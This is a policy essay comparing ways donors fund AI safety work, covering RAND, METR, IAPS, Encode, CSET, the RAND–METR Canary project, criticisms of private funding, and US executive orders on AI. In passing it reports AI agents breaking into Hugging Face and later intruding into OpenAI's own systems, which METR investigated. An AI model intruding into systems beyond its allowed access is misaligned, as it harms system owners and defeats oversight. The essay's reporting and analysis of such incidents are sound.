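OpenAI could remove any nonpublic information from the published account. METR states on the first page that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. METR also acknowledged that it thought about how its report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by the conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) contains a similar admission, and the companies in that project could drop out silently.

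METR's funding is independent of the AI companies, but it relies on them for access. OpenAI set the dates that the investigation covered, and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems was out of scope. An official accident investigator with legal powers could have demanded records outside that scope. METR had to be invited, and it needs companies to keep inviting it, much as an FFRDC needs its sponsor to renew its agreement.

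### Policy research at a smaller scale

RAND also does policy research, so a donor has particular reason to ask what an independent organization would add in that field. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) was operating by January 2024, when Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $2.9 million for salaries and other running costs. Open Philanthropy (2024) added $828,000 in April.

IAPS is a borderline case of an independent organization because it has no board of its own. According to IAPS, it operates under Rethink Priorities, a California think tank that handles its administration, and answers to that think tank's board. This arrangement is called fiscal sponsorship and is unrelated to federal agencies' sponsorship of FFRDCs. It lets a new group hire researchers before it has a payroll office, which reduces RAND's head start. IAPS accepts no money from for-profit organizations.

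In its review of 2025, IAPS (2025) counted eight major reports, more than 40 media features and ten new staff. Two bills in Congress drew on its research. The Chip Security Act used its work on location verification, a way of checking where exported AI chips end up, and the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act used its idea for a whistleblower program at the Commerce Department bureau that enforces export controls. IAPS also contributed to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, and it sees its recommendations in the plan's provisions on location verification and research priorities.

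These are IAPS's own claims, and legislators may cite research in a bill they would have written anyway. But the claims are more specific than most think tanks' claims of influence, and anyone can compare the bills with the reports.

Nothing on the list looks too risky for RAND to have published. RAND has researchers who study AI chips, and IAPS's work on gaps in the federal government's AI security workforce is close to RAND's usual work. Independence seems to have helped IAPS focus on its subject more than it has helped it take risks. It has also made IAPS a place to train people for the field. More than 5,600 people applied for its 2025 fellowship, and it took 29, or about one in 190. Many capable people apparently want to do this work but cannot find a place to do it.

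### Encode and the state laws

The case for independence is clearest for advocacy groups, because they do work that RAND declines to do. Sneha Revanur founded one such group, Encode, in July 2020, while in high school. It began as a network of student volunteers and now lists ten staff, most of them in Washington. Its donors include the Heising-Simons Foundation, the Archewell Foundation, the Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Encode refuses money from corporations, foreign governments and executives at top AI companies.

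Encode co-sponsored SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that was vetoed. A narrower bill, SB 53, became law on September 29, 2025. It requires the largest AI developers to be open about their safety measures and protects employees who report dangers. In California, an outside group can formally sponsor a bill, which usually means helping to write it and organizing support. A California State Assembly analysis lists three sponsors of SB 53: Encode, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. Economic Security California Action confirms in *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53* (2025) that Encode helped lead a campaign lasting several years.

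The sponsors had to make concessions. The Assembly's analysis lists changes that cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. The sponsors also had industry support from Anthropic, which backed the bill.

Encode also says it played a part in New York's RAISE Act and in the law that Illinois enacted on July 6, 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that Illinois went further than California and New York by requiring large developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year. A safety advocacy group has therefore helped create work for safety organizations that can do audits, although METR would be an awkward choice as a paid auditor because it refuses to take companies' money.

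Revanur told Qureshi in a May 2026 interview that many companies were already publishing safety plans voluntarily, and she does not claim that the laws do much directly. She thinks they matter because they give large states some capacity to regulate AI, which those states could use quickly if the federal government does nothing. She also thinks each law makes the next one easier, and the Illinois audits, which California had not adopted, are some evidence for that. The argument about capacity is harder to check because it depends on what the states do in a future emergency.

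Encode enters political and legal disputes that a federal contractor would avoid. It helped organize opposition to proposals in Congress that would have blocked state AI laws, an idea with support in the White House. It also filed a court brief opposing OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company. OpenAI responded by subpoenaing Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, and a sheriff's deputy served him at home during dinner.

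More surprisingly, some of Encode's results are in defense policy. It claims credit for a provision in the fiscal 2025 defense authorization act. The provision makes it US policy that AI must never compromise nuclear safeguards and that any nuclear launch requires a positive act by the president. Although RAND has Strategic Command as a client and has studied nuclear weapons for most of its history, a small group founded by a teenager could still ask Congress to add a sentence to the law.

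Opponents can far outspend Encode. According to Revanur, Leading the Future, a political action committee that opposes AI regulation, had $125 million. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, found that the committee had spent only $28.4 million by mid-October and had raised nothing in the previous quarter. It spent $8.2 million of that opposing Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act in New York and was running for Congress. Bores lost, but the winner has since endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

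### The Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) tried to do in Congress what Encode did in the states, and it lasted about two years. It wanted a federal office with power over the most advanced AI systems, independent verification of their safety, and security requirements for AI hardware. Its staff held more than 400 meetings with congressional offices. In 2025 its director, Jason Green-Lowe, publicly appealed for money, saying that traditional donors had declined to continue funding CAIP and that it would close within 30 days without new support. Kraus announced the closure in *AI Policy Weekly #77* and attributed it to a lack of funding.

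The reasons donors declined are less certain. Some were CAIP's own doing. It hired too quickly, put people in jobs that did not suit them, and lost two members of its founding team early. Donors were also warier of advocacy than of research, because clumsy lobbying can turn an issue partisan or produce a bad law, while a weak research paper usually just wastes money. Tax rules made funding harder still, because foundations that can easily fund a charity often cannot fund a group that exists to lobby.

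CAIP's central demand had a chance of succeeding. About a year after it closed, Illinois made outside audits compulsory. A group with government contracts or a wider range of subjects might have survived until then. CAIP had one subject and one kind of income, and when that income stopped, it lost most of its relationships on Capitol Hill. Green-Lowe had warned that closing would make it harder for later advocates to be heard.

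METR, IAPS and Encode are still operating and can publish lists of their achievements. Donors deciding whether to found a new group should also give some weight to groups that have closed, such as CAIP.

### Who uses the work

A common objection, which has some merit, is that these groups mostly talk to one another. Greenblatt investigated OpenAI as a Redwood employee on contract to METR, and METR now lists him among its staff. CAIP's last planned podcast featured Peter Wildeford of IAPS. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has supported METR, Encode and CAIP. According to the Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left*, the head of Secure AI Project spent seven years at Open Philanthropy, its policy director worked there too, and the group does not disclose its donors. A skeptical legislator could reasonably wonder how many separate opinions these groups represent.

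Although these organizations share staff and donors, their audience includes governments. The European AI Office, which oversees the EU's rules for advanced AI models, pays METR for technical assistance. Britain's AI Security Institute is both a partner and a funder, and at least one government unit uses software METR built to run evaluations. Illinois's governor had Encode at the signing of the state's AI law. IAPS's *Introducing the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* describes nonpublic work and quick briefings for decision-makers, which would be pointless if no officials wanted them.

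The best evidence that independent safety organizations have influence outside their own circle comes from OpenAI, which had no reason to do them a favor. During one of the worst embarrassments in its history, OpenAI let METR's team read its agents' reasoning, and it then asked them back twice. A year earlier, it had considered Encode important enough to subpoena.

The evidence is much thinner for defense and intelligence agencies, the part of the government that RAND knows best. METR names no such agency among its partners or clients. The public bodies it does name are a consortium run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a California cybersecurity task force, and the British and European AI offices.

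## Two other positions: joint arrangements, and objections to private funding of either

Donors have tried at least twice to combine an established institution's name with a new group's focus. They put a new center inside Georgetown University, and they paid RAND and METR to run a project together. Supporters of these arrangements think donors don't have to choose between old institutions and new ones. Others object to any private funding of policy advice, so they think donors should fund neither.

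### A new center inside Georgetown

In January 2019 Open Philanthropy recommended $55 million over five years for Georgetown to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), with Jason Matheny as director. According to Georgetown University's *Largest U.S. Center on Artificial Intelligence Policy Comes to Georgetown*, the university won the center over several other leading universities because of its role in Washington policy circles and its interest in the ethics of policy. Georgetown did not supply the money, and *CSET Receives $42 Million Grant, Set to Self-Fund Through 2025*, an article in the student newspaper The Hoya, reports that CSET relies on outside organizations for funding.

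Much of the founding team could have come from a defense research center. Dewey Murdick had been chief analytics officer at the Department of Homeland Security. William Hannas had been the CIA's main open-source analyst of Chinese science and technology, and Michael Sulmeyer had worked on cyber policy in the Office of the Secretary of Defense. Helen Toner came from Open Philanthropy itself.

These backgrounds suited the donor's purpose. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* argues that national security officials often focus too much on technological superiority, which does nothing to prevent accidents or arms races. Former officials could make that point to people who already knew them. Open Philanthropy had checked Matheny's reputation with defense and intelligence leaders before making the grant.

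Open Philanthropy warned that it would have to reconsider its support for CSET if Matheny left. He joined the White House in March 2021, and that August, with Murdick in charge of CSET, Open Philanthropy recommended another $38.92 million over three years. So its confidence in CSET did not depend entirely on Matheny. He has not yet left RAND, and it is unclear whether support there would also continue without him.

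Published totals for Open Philanthropy's grants to CSET differ. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) gives $97 million for 2019 to 2021, which is probably the original $55 million plus a $42 million increase that CSET announced in August 2021. CSET said the increase had brought its total funding to more than $100 million. But Open Philanthropy also recommended $8 million in January 2021, and its three grants add up to $101.92 million. This figure is better because it comes from the donor's own records and CSET (2023) lists Open Philanthropy as having given at least $100 million.

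CSET's 2023 list groups everyone who had given since its founding by size of gift. The ranges for donors other than Open Philanthropy add up to between $5 million and $22 million, so Open Philanthropy had supplied roughly 82 to 95 percent of the total. The next-largest donors were the Musk Foundation, the NobleReach Foundation and the Hewlett Foundation, at $1 million to $6 million each.

CSET sought other funders from early on. In January 2020 it started a project on AI and cybersecurity with funding from Hewlett, and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation later gave $250,000 for the project. At the end of 2023 Murdick promised to diversify further. CSET's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists donors including Microsoft, Google Research, the National Science Foundation and a safety fund run by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

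CSET's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) does not list Open Philanthropy, under its old name or its new one, among the 2025 donors. Open Philanthropy's earlier grants were meant to last through 2025, so it may simply have made no new gift that year. The largest donors, at $1 million or more each, were Craig Falls, an individual, and Google's charitable arm. Apple, the defense contractor Leidos and the chipmaker Nvidia gave smaller amounts. CSET now has an advisory board and a membership program for supporters, including companies, who want more contact with its experts.

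This funding base is wider, but it creates conflicts of interest that CSET did not have when one foundation paid for nearly everything. CSET has accepted gifts from Nvidia and Google, both of which METR would have refused. Nvidia sells AI chips, and CSET studies export controls on them, but Nvidia gave less than $15,000, which is hardly enough to sway anyone. Google's gift is a greater concern because CSET also studies how governments should regulate AI companies.

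As part of Georgetown, CSET is subject to the university's rules. CSET's *Funding Policy* places the center under the university's policy on financial conflicts of interest, and CSET adds its own register of staff interests. The university also influences how much legal risk its researchers can take. According to the Wikipedia article *Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, Georgetown at first refused to cover the legal costs of a CSET author threatened with legal action over a report. An independent group could have made that decision itself, though it too might not have had the money to defend the author.

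A donor who wanted to repeat the experiment would look for a host that officials respect, commit money for several years, and help the center find a second large donor well before the first commitment ran out.

### Canary

Canary is a joint project of RAND and METR, which remain separate organizations. METR studies whether the most advanced AI systems can carry out long tasks autonomously. RAND mainly studies misuse, such as whether a system could help someone make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack. Testing for autonomy takes engineers who can set up realistic computer tasks for an AI agent, while testing for biological misuse takes people who know which steps in making a weapon are hard.

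METR has also worked with the companies before, and according to the Audacious Project, it carried out the first independent evaluations of autonomous AI capabilities. RAND brings biosecurity specialists, policy analysts and government clients. It also gains a new kind of work from Canary, which Matheny called the first RAND project to assess advanced AI systems while they are still in development. The project aims to make it possible by 2027 for any new AI system to go through rigorous safety tests before its release.

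It is less clear who controls what Canary publishes. RAND promises to share results with the AI community but does not say who must approve them first. A joint report would presumably have to satisfy both RAND's quality review and METR's policies.

Confidentiality makes this harder. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. A RAND analyst on the same project might not know which company's model METR was testing. According to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies in METR's 2026 study of their internal AI agents could also approve METR's use of their nonpublic evidence. A Canary report on similar terms would need three approvals, and the company's would be the hardest to get if the findings were bad.

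The partners also share a donor, the Audacious Project, though its money comes from a wider group of backers than CSET's did. They include the Gates Foundation, MacKenzie Scott and the Skoll Foundation, none of them known mainly for funding AI safety. If the project withdrew its support, both halves of Canary would lose money at once, but METR has other donors and RAND has a separate Canary grant from Open Philanthropy.

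With Canary, METR does not have to build a biosecurity team and a network of government clients, and RAND does not have to build an engineering team like METR's. But METR does not gain the special access of an FFRDC, and neither partner will campaign for a law if the tests go badly. Donors would do better to fund each partner directly, so that neither controls the other's budget, and to ask for written publication rules before the tests produce an awkward result.

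### The case against private money

A better choice of recipient would not satisfy people who object to the money itself.

Conservative critics object mainly that donors influence AI policy without being accountable to voters, who can remove a president for regulating AI badly. In letters to federal agencies in 2024, Senator Ted Cruz raised concerns that AI fellows were "shaping federal policy to benefit their organizations' funders and not the American people." He argued that large AI companies were using such people to advance rules that would hurt their competitors.

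The Washington Examiner offers CSET as an example. While in the White House, Matheny brought in Ben Buchanan of CSET under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a law that lets agencies borrow staff from universities and think tanks. Buchanan helped design limits on exporting advanced chips to China. Dustin Moskovitz, whose money had paid for most of CSET, was a major early investor in Anthropic, which later urged the Trump administration to keep the limits.

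The example shows a conflict of interest more clearly than it shows a donor directing policy. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, but the government reimbursed the university every month. Buchanan says that he followed all the ethics rules and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. When Open Philanthropy first funded CSET, one of the risks it listed was that the center might lead to regulation too early. A donor trying to buy regulation would be unlikely to worry about that, although Open Philanthropy may have changed its mind since.

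Conservative critics want donors to stay away from policies that affect their own investments and to stop paying for groups that supply staff to the agencies writing the rules. Moskovitz partly met this objection in 2025, when he moved his Anthropic stake, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict.

Progressive critics worry more about which problems get attention. In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff distinguish the donors and researchers who focus on catastrophic AI risk from a separate AI ethics movement, more concerned with discrimination, transparency and the power of those who build and use AI. They describe the first group as an elite-led project closely tied to a few major donors, and they report the criticism that AI safety is a "near-monoculture." Someone who loses a job because of a biased hiring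 program can show the harm now, but Campos and Schiff point out that some of the harms the first group fears may appear only in the future, so the group gets little feedback on whether its strategy works.

It is hard to know how much attention private money diverts. Donors who fear a catastrophe might not otherwise give to civil rights groups, and the two movements want some of the same things, including independent audits. But a congressional committee can hold a limited number of hearings, and well-funded groups are better placed to suggest subjects for them.

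The other progressive complaint is that fear of AI helps AI companies. Ringer (2026), in *AI Company Leaders Capitalize on Fear to Lobby for Regulations*, argues that talk of AI systems turning on humanity lets companies blame their tools for harm caused by their own decisions. Ringer criticizes company leaders, but the argument would also apply to donors who fund researchers who describe AI in the same way.

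METR's work on the Hugging Face break-in partly answers this objection. METR took the agents' behavior seriously and still identified human mistakes, such as the impossible tasks, so research on dangerous AI can make a company look more responsible for an accident. Whether safety rules protect large companies from small rivals, as critics charge, depends on the rule. A license that every developer needed probably would, but California's SB 53 puts its main duties on the largest developers.

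A donor who accepted the progressive case would fund work on harms that people already suffer and research on the conduct of AI companies. That donor would also avoid any group that takes money from those companies, which would now rule out CSET.

Some objections are about procedure and would apply even if the donors were right about AI. One such objection is that research that guides public policy should get public money, and that applicants should compete for it openly and on merit. Public agencies such as the National Science Foundation invite proposals and ask outside experts to judge them, whereas Open Philanthropy chose RAND for its discretionary gifts without any public comparison.

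Writing for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, Winters (2022) makes a related case in *Playing Both Sides*. He objects that a philanthropic initiative of Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, indirectly paid the salary of an official at the White House science office. Schmidt had also chaired a national commission on AI, which opened its meetings and records to the public only after Winters's organization sued. Matheny had served on that commission, and Schmidt gave money to CSET in 2025. Winters wants Congress and the agencies to pay for oversight of AI themselves, so they do not have to rely on outside groups with conflicts of interest.

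Defense research centers would have trouble meeting the demand for open competition even if they had no private donors, because their sponsors can keep renewing their agreements without competition. Competition also works less well in a small field, where the people qualified to judge a proposal often know the applicants.

A donor who accepts this objection could press Congress for a larger public research program. A donor who still wanted to give could hold an open competition and let outside reviewers choose the winners and publish their reasons. The Audacious Project, which accepts applications from many fields, is closer to such a competition than a gift to RAND's president is. Canary was one of ten projects the Audacious Project backed in 2024.

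### The replies

Defenders of private funding usually begin with the government's lack of expertise. When CSET opened, Matheny said that demand for AI policy analysis had grown much faster than supply. Buchanan points out that Congress passed the personnel law to bring technical academics into government, and that both Biden and Trump used it to hire AI experts. Congress could pay for more experts of its own, as Winters wants, but agencies would still need advice until those experts arrived. However, Congress may feel less need to pay for experts while donors are paying for them.

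This reply has some historical support. Muehlhauser recounts that Carnegie and MacArthur grants paid for work on securing Soviet nuclear weapons. A strict ban on private money would have excluded those grants. Congress still had to vote for the program that followed, and taxpayers funded it.

Defenders also say that other interests would keep paying for policy work if AI safety donors stopped. Schmidt's commission included executives from Google, Oracle and Amazon, and the political committee Leading the Future spends heavily against AI regulation. If only the safety donors withdrew, officials would hear relatively more from companies. This is a good reason for one donor not to quit alone, but a weaker reply to anyone who wants the same limits on all private funders.

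Finally, donors often choose people who already agree with them, as the Washington Examiner itself points out. Open Philanthropy acknowledged doing this at CSET. It praised Matheny for his unusual attention to the risks of new technology and for broadly sharing its interest in doing as much good as possible at low cost. It had no need to tell him what to think, and there is no reason to suppose he changed his views for the money.

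But the money still affected which views had 60 full-time staff supporting them. A donor concerned about this could reserve part of its budget for capable researchers who disagree with it about AI.

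## How quickly each route reaches decision-makers, and whether they believe it

The best evidence that RAND can reach decision-makers quickly comes from 2023. In April, Open Philanthropy made the first of its large AI grants to RAND. On September 19, Jeff Alstott, a senior information scientist at RAND, gave a Senate subcommittee six recommendations for controlling powerful AI systems. On October 30, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which covered most of the same subjects. The order came about six months after the grant, which is very quick for a policy grant if it contributed much to the order.

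### RAND and Executive Order 14110

In *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, Alstott (2023) argued that the government needed to see every stage of an advanced model's development, from the chips to the release. Two of the testimony's six recommendations concerned gene synthesis, the making of DNA to order, because AI might help someone design a dangerous virus that a synthesis company would then unknowingly produce. The executive order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), also covers workers, civil rights and immigration. Section 4, on safety and security, is the part to compare with the testimony.

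| Alstott's recommendation | What section 4 did |
|---|---|
| Owners report large computing clusters (for example, over 10,000 advanced chips), secure them, and check who is running very large computations | Owners report clusters above 10²⁰ operations per second. The Commerce Department proposes identity and reporting rules for foreign cloud customers only |
| Developers protect models trained with over 10²⁶ operations from theft | Developers above the same threshold report what protection they have |
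| Independent assessors test these models, and the government can hold back unsafe ones | Developers report the results of their safety tests. Nobody gets the power to hold a model back |
| A safe harbor lets companies and agencies share safety problems | Nothing comparable |
| Sellers of gene synthesis services and machines verify their customers | A federal framework encourages sellers to screen customers |
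| Sellers screen orders over a set length (for example, 50 base pairs) for dangerous sequences | The same framework encourages screening, and federally funded researchers must buy from sellers that follow it |

The order addresses the subjects of five of the six recommendations but adopts none of the recommendations in full, although Senator Ted Cruz later claimed that it captured all six, in a letter that the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published. On AI models, Alstott mostly recommended requiring certain actions, and the order instead required reports on those actions. The order also set a higher threshold for computing clusters. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, could perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second in training, so a cluster would need about 100,000 of them to reach the threshold, ten times the number in Alstott's example.

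The closest match is the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which Alstott described as several times more than anyone had yet used to make an AI system. White House staff may have taken the number from RAND or been discussing it with RAND for months, or both may have got it from someone else.

So we can't tell from the wording who wrote what, and the other evidence is mostly secondhand. According to Cruz's letter, which relies on reporting by Politico, Matheny acknowledged days before the signing that RAND had helped the White House draft the order. A RAND spokesperson later described the help as initial recommendations for some provisions, which seems to be as much as RAND has confirmed. Politico reported a larger role, in which Alstott and other RAND staff supplied "substantial" written drafts and worked on section 4 in particular.

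Sella Nevo, who directed RAND's Meselson Center, did push back. He told VentureBeat that neither he nor the center had been directly involved in the order or even aware of it, though their work might have indirectly influenced its non-security parts. He added that AI companies had promised the White House to protect their model weights (the learned numbers a thief would need to copy a model) months before RAND's report on the subject. He also saw nothing to apologize for in advising policymakers, which he said "is literally what we do." But Nevo was speaking for one small center, and his denial doesn't contradict what Politico reported about Alstott.

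### RAND's access, or Matheny's and Alstott's?

Alstott told the senators that he had worked at the White House as an assistant director at the Office of Science and Technology Policy and a director at the National Security Council. Politico, as relayed by VentureBeat, reported that Matheny had worked with him in both offices before the two joined RAND in 2022. When the White House wanted help with an AI order in 2023, its staff could have called two former colleagues. They might have made the same calls if both men had gone to a new organization instead.

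The dates also show that RAND had access to Congress before it received Open Philanthropy's gift. Matheny (2023) addressed the House intelligence committee on February 28 (*Jason Matheny Statement to the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence*) and testified to the Senate's homeland security committee on March 8 (*Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI*). The gift came the following month, so it did not get RAND that access, though it may have paid for people who worked out the details of RAND's proposals.

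The Senate Homeland Security Committee's *Advanced Technology* (2023) lists Alstott as a witness alongside Dewey Murdick, who ran Georgetown's CSET, then four years old. Murdick and Matheny had also appeared together in June, at the hearing recorded in the House Science Committee's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023). RAND's seven decades of government work therefore gave it no obvious advantage over CSET in getting invited to testify. But CSET is an awkward example of a new organization, because it had Georgetown's name and Matheny had been its first director. An invitation to testify is also worth much less than a request for draft text.

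RAND's defenders can answer that the two men ended up there because RAND already had what they would have had to build at a new organization. There is also some evidence that RAND's access does not depend on them. In March 2025, after the White House had changed parties, Jim Mitre, who heads the RAND division that contains its AI centers, testified to the Senate Armed Services Committee. The Washington Times (2025) reports his warning that artificial general intelligence might suddenly produce a "wonder weapon," such as an unmatched ability to break into an enemy's computer networks.

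That supports the case for RAND as an institution, but only in Congress, which invites many people. The 2023 order is the only good example of access to the White House, and personal connections explain it at least as well as RAND's name does.

### How long other organizations took

Among independent groups, Encode and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) have the clearest dates. RAND's time in the table starts at the first large AI gift, because a donor would start counting then.

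| Organization | Start | Policy use | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | April 2023 | Recommendations for Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | 6 months |
| IAPS | By January 2024 | Two bills in Congress and the AI Action Plan, 2025 | Probably 1 to 2 years |
| Encode | July 2020 | Nuclear provision in the defense authorization act, December 2024 | 4 years, 5 months |
| Encode | July 2020 | California's SB 53, September 2025 | 5 years, 2 months |

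Only the last row is confirmed by a legislature's own records. The claims about the two bills, the Action Plan and the nuclear provision come from IAPS and Encode themselves, and the account of RAND's role comes from reported statements by its president and spokesperson.

Counting from 2020 puts Encode at a disadvantage because it began as a student network. Encode also needed a legislature to pass its bills, while a president can sign an executive order alone. IAPS is the fairer comparison because it hired professional researchers. If a donor could be sure of starting another organization like IAPS, funding an established center instead would save perhaps a year.

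Donors can't count on that. The Center for AI Policy found plenty of people willing to meet its staff, but it closed without getting its main proposals into law. METR's speed is harder to judge because its account doesn't say when a government first used its software or advice.

### The House Science Committee's letter

RAND's access to decision-makers did not guarantee that they would believe it. Biden's order had led to a new AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and the institute planned to pay outside organizations for research. On December 14, 2023, six weeks after Biden signed the order, leaders of the House Science Committee wrote to NIST's director to question how the institute would choose those organizations. The Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee's *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023)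 lists six signatories, three from each party, including the committee's chairman, Frank Lucas, and its senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren.

House lawmakers complained that findings in AI safety research were "often self-referential" and had not improved through expert criticism. They wanted NIST to hold grant recipients to the standards of other federally funded science and asked for a briefing. Nextgov/FCW's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST's new AI grant funding* adds that the members did not want to pay for invalid tests or for research that companies kept secret.

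DailyAI's *Congress concerned about RAND's influence on AI safety body* reports that the letter criticized organizations for citing research that had "failed to go through robust review processes, such as academic peer review." The letter did not name RAND, but its example was a RAND report on AI and biological attacks. The same committee had invited Matheny to testify in June.

NIST would not say whom it planned to pay. DailyAI reports that NIST had engaged two groups, and suggests that the committee's real worry was RAND's influence. There seems to be no public record of an award from the institute to RAND, so it is unclear whether a partnership went ahead.

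### The biological-attack study

The committee cited an early version of the report. In October 2023, a RAND newsletter, *Could AI Be Misused to Plan Biological Attacks?* (2023), called the study "preliminary." *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) followed in January 2024 with the full results on whether the language models of summer 2023 made such attacks easier to plan.

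Forty-five people, 27 from RAND and 18 from Gryphon Scientific, played the attackers in teams of three. The main experiment used 12 teams and four scenarios, one of them about a doomsday cult. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and two others also had one of two unnamed language models. The teams had seven weeks, and each member could spend up to 80 hours on the plan. Four biology experts then scored each plan's biological feasibility from 1 to 9, and four security experts scored its operational feasibility. Each plan's final score was the geometric mean of the two, so a low score on either measure pulled it down.

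Plans from teams with a language model scored slightly lower on average (3.30) than plans from teams with only the internet (3.52), but a gap at least this large would turn up about 64 percent of the time if the models made no difference (p = 0.64). None of the plans was rated satisfactory.

With so few teams, the study could have missed a modest effect. The published scores imply a 95 percent confidence interval that runs from about 1.2 points worse to about 0.8 points better. The makeup of a team also seemed to matter more than whether it had a model. The highest score, 5.24, went to an extra team of people who were skilled at getting around models' safeguards, but the authors traced the team's success on the biology to careful reading of published papers. (That team's score may also be too high, because only four experts judged it and they skipped the group discussion, which had lowered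 the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average.)

RAND stated in the report that it did not measure how far the models were from being useful to an attacker, but it was less careful in summing up the result. It concluded that language models do not increase the risk of such an attack, which a study of 12 teams can't show. Walsh (2024) criticized this conclusion in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*.

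When the committee criticized the study, RAND replied that it had been peer reviewed. The final report's acknowledgments list three peer reviewers: a RAND researcher, a RAND adjunct, and an adjunct at the Institute for Defense Analyses. A Georgetown professor who gave detailed comments was also a RAND adjunct. These are qualified people, including a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon. But in academic peer review a journal usually picks the reviewers, and this list probably would not have reassured a committee worried about a "self-referential" field. The acknowledgments in the October version, which the committee had cited, mention only a final management review.

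Some of the committee's other complaints also apply to the RAND study. RAND did not name the models, so nobody outside could repeat the test on them. The study also covered only planning, while most of the difficulty in making a biological weapon may lie in the laboratory work.

The study counts in RAND's favor against the more damaging suspicion, that AI safety money buys frightening results. Gifts and RAND's own operating income paid for it, and it found no measurable increase in risk. Alstott, who oversaw the portfolio that included the study, had told the Senate in September that existing models were "already capable of assisting nonstate actors with biological attacks." RAND published the finding even though it undercut that testimony. Both can be true, since a model can assist someone without being more useful than a search engine, but I doubt that many senators understood the testimony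 that way.

RAND has since published a more alarming report, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), which concluded that newer models can already guide a motivated user toward a weapon and called for better tests. This does not show that the earlier study was wrong, because the models had improved in the meantime. But an official who wants RAND's view of the danger has to check the date on the report.

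The episode weakens the idea that donors can give AI safety research more credibility by funding it at RAND. Senior members of both parties treated RAND's work on this subject as part of AI safety research and doubted it as they doubted the whole field. They might have been harsher on a new group, but they also might not have noticed its report.

### Revocation in 2025

President Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office and less than 15 months after it was issued. Whatever RAND had contributed to it stopped being federal policy, except where agencies had already acted.

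The AI Safety Institute survived at first. In February, *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency* (Meyer, 2025) covered reports that NIST was about to lose up to 500 employees, and noted that most of the institute's staff were new enough to be easy to fire. Three nonprofits, including the Center for AI Policy but not RAND, objected in the article. The institute continued under a new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

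In May 2026, that center announced agreements to test some models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release. *Trump's AI policies sound oh so familiar* (Nusca, 2026) includes a report that describes the administration as close to bringing back many of Biden's policies. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, said on television that AI companies should release future models only after showing they were safe, "just like an FDA drug."

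The order that Trump signed on June 2 did not go that far. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that Executive Order 14409 asks companies to give the government 30 days with a new model before other trusted partners get it. Participation is voluntary. The National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies are to develop classified tests of what models can do in cyberattacks. These tests will determine which models the order covers. The report notes that some of the order's tasks resemble those in Biden's order, but that the focus has moved from AI safety to security.

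Trump's 2026 order comes closer than Biden's 2023 order to one of Alstott's ideas, a safe harbor for sharing safety problems. Biden's order had none, while Trump's sets up a clearinghouse for information about AI-related vulnerabilities and threats. The clearinghouse is narrower than what Alstott wanted, and there is no sign that anyone took the idea from the testimony. Alstott had also suggested that the government could hold back a model after an independent assessment found it unsafe. In 2026 the administration took a rougher version of that step when it made Anthropic suspend access to an advanced model, on what the Brennan Center calls "vaguely specified national security concerns."

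The administration reversed itself in response to new models that were unusually good at finding ways into computer systems, so probably no think tank deserves credit for the change. Earlier research may have given officials ideas to draw on when those models appeared, which is roughly what Alstott's supporters would hope, but nobody seems to have traced the 2026 order to RAND's work.

### Who had the administration's ear in 2026

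AI companies clearly reached decision-makers before Trump signed the AI executive order. Encode reported in May that the administration was meeting with technology companies about Anthropic's Mythos and other models that might threaten cybersecurity. According to Defense One (2026), the White House dropped a stricter version of the order about two weeks before the signing, after industry complained of overregulation. An earlier outline had called for 90 days with each model instead of 30, and the final order bars agencies from requiring licenses. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) describes the result as more favorable to industry.

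The president's formal science advisers lean the same way. The Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group against corporate influence, counts one scientist among the first appointees to the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (*PCAST is Another Lever of Corporate Influence*, 2026). It describes the council as full of billionaires and people from large technology and cryptocurrency companies. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, co-chairs the council.

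No public account of the order's drafting seems to name RAND, CSET or any independent safety organization as a contributor. RAND may be closer to the work than those accounts suggest. The NSA, which leads on the classified tests, was a RAND client in fiscal 2025, and work for the NSA might never become public. Of the policy groups compared here, only IAPS claims a specific contribution to this administration's AI policy, in the 2025 Action Plan.

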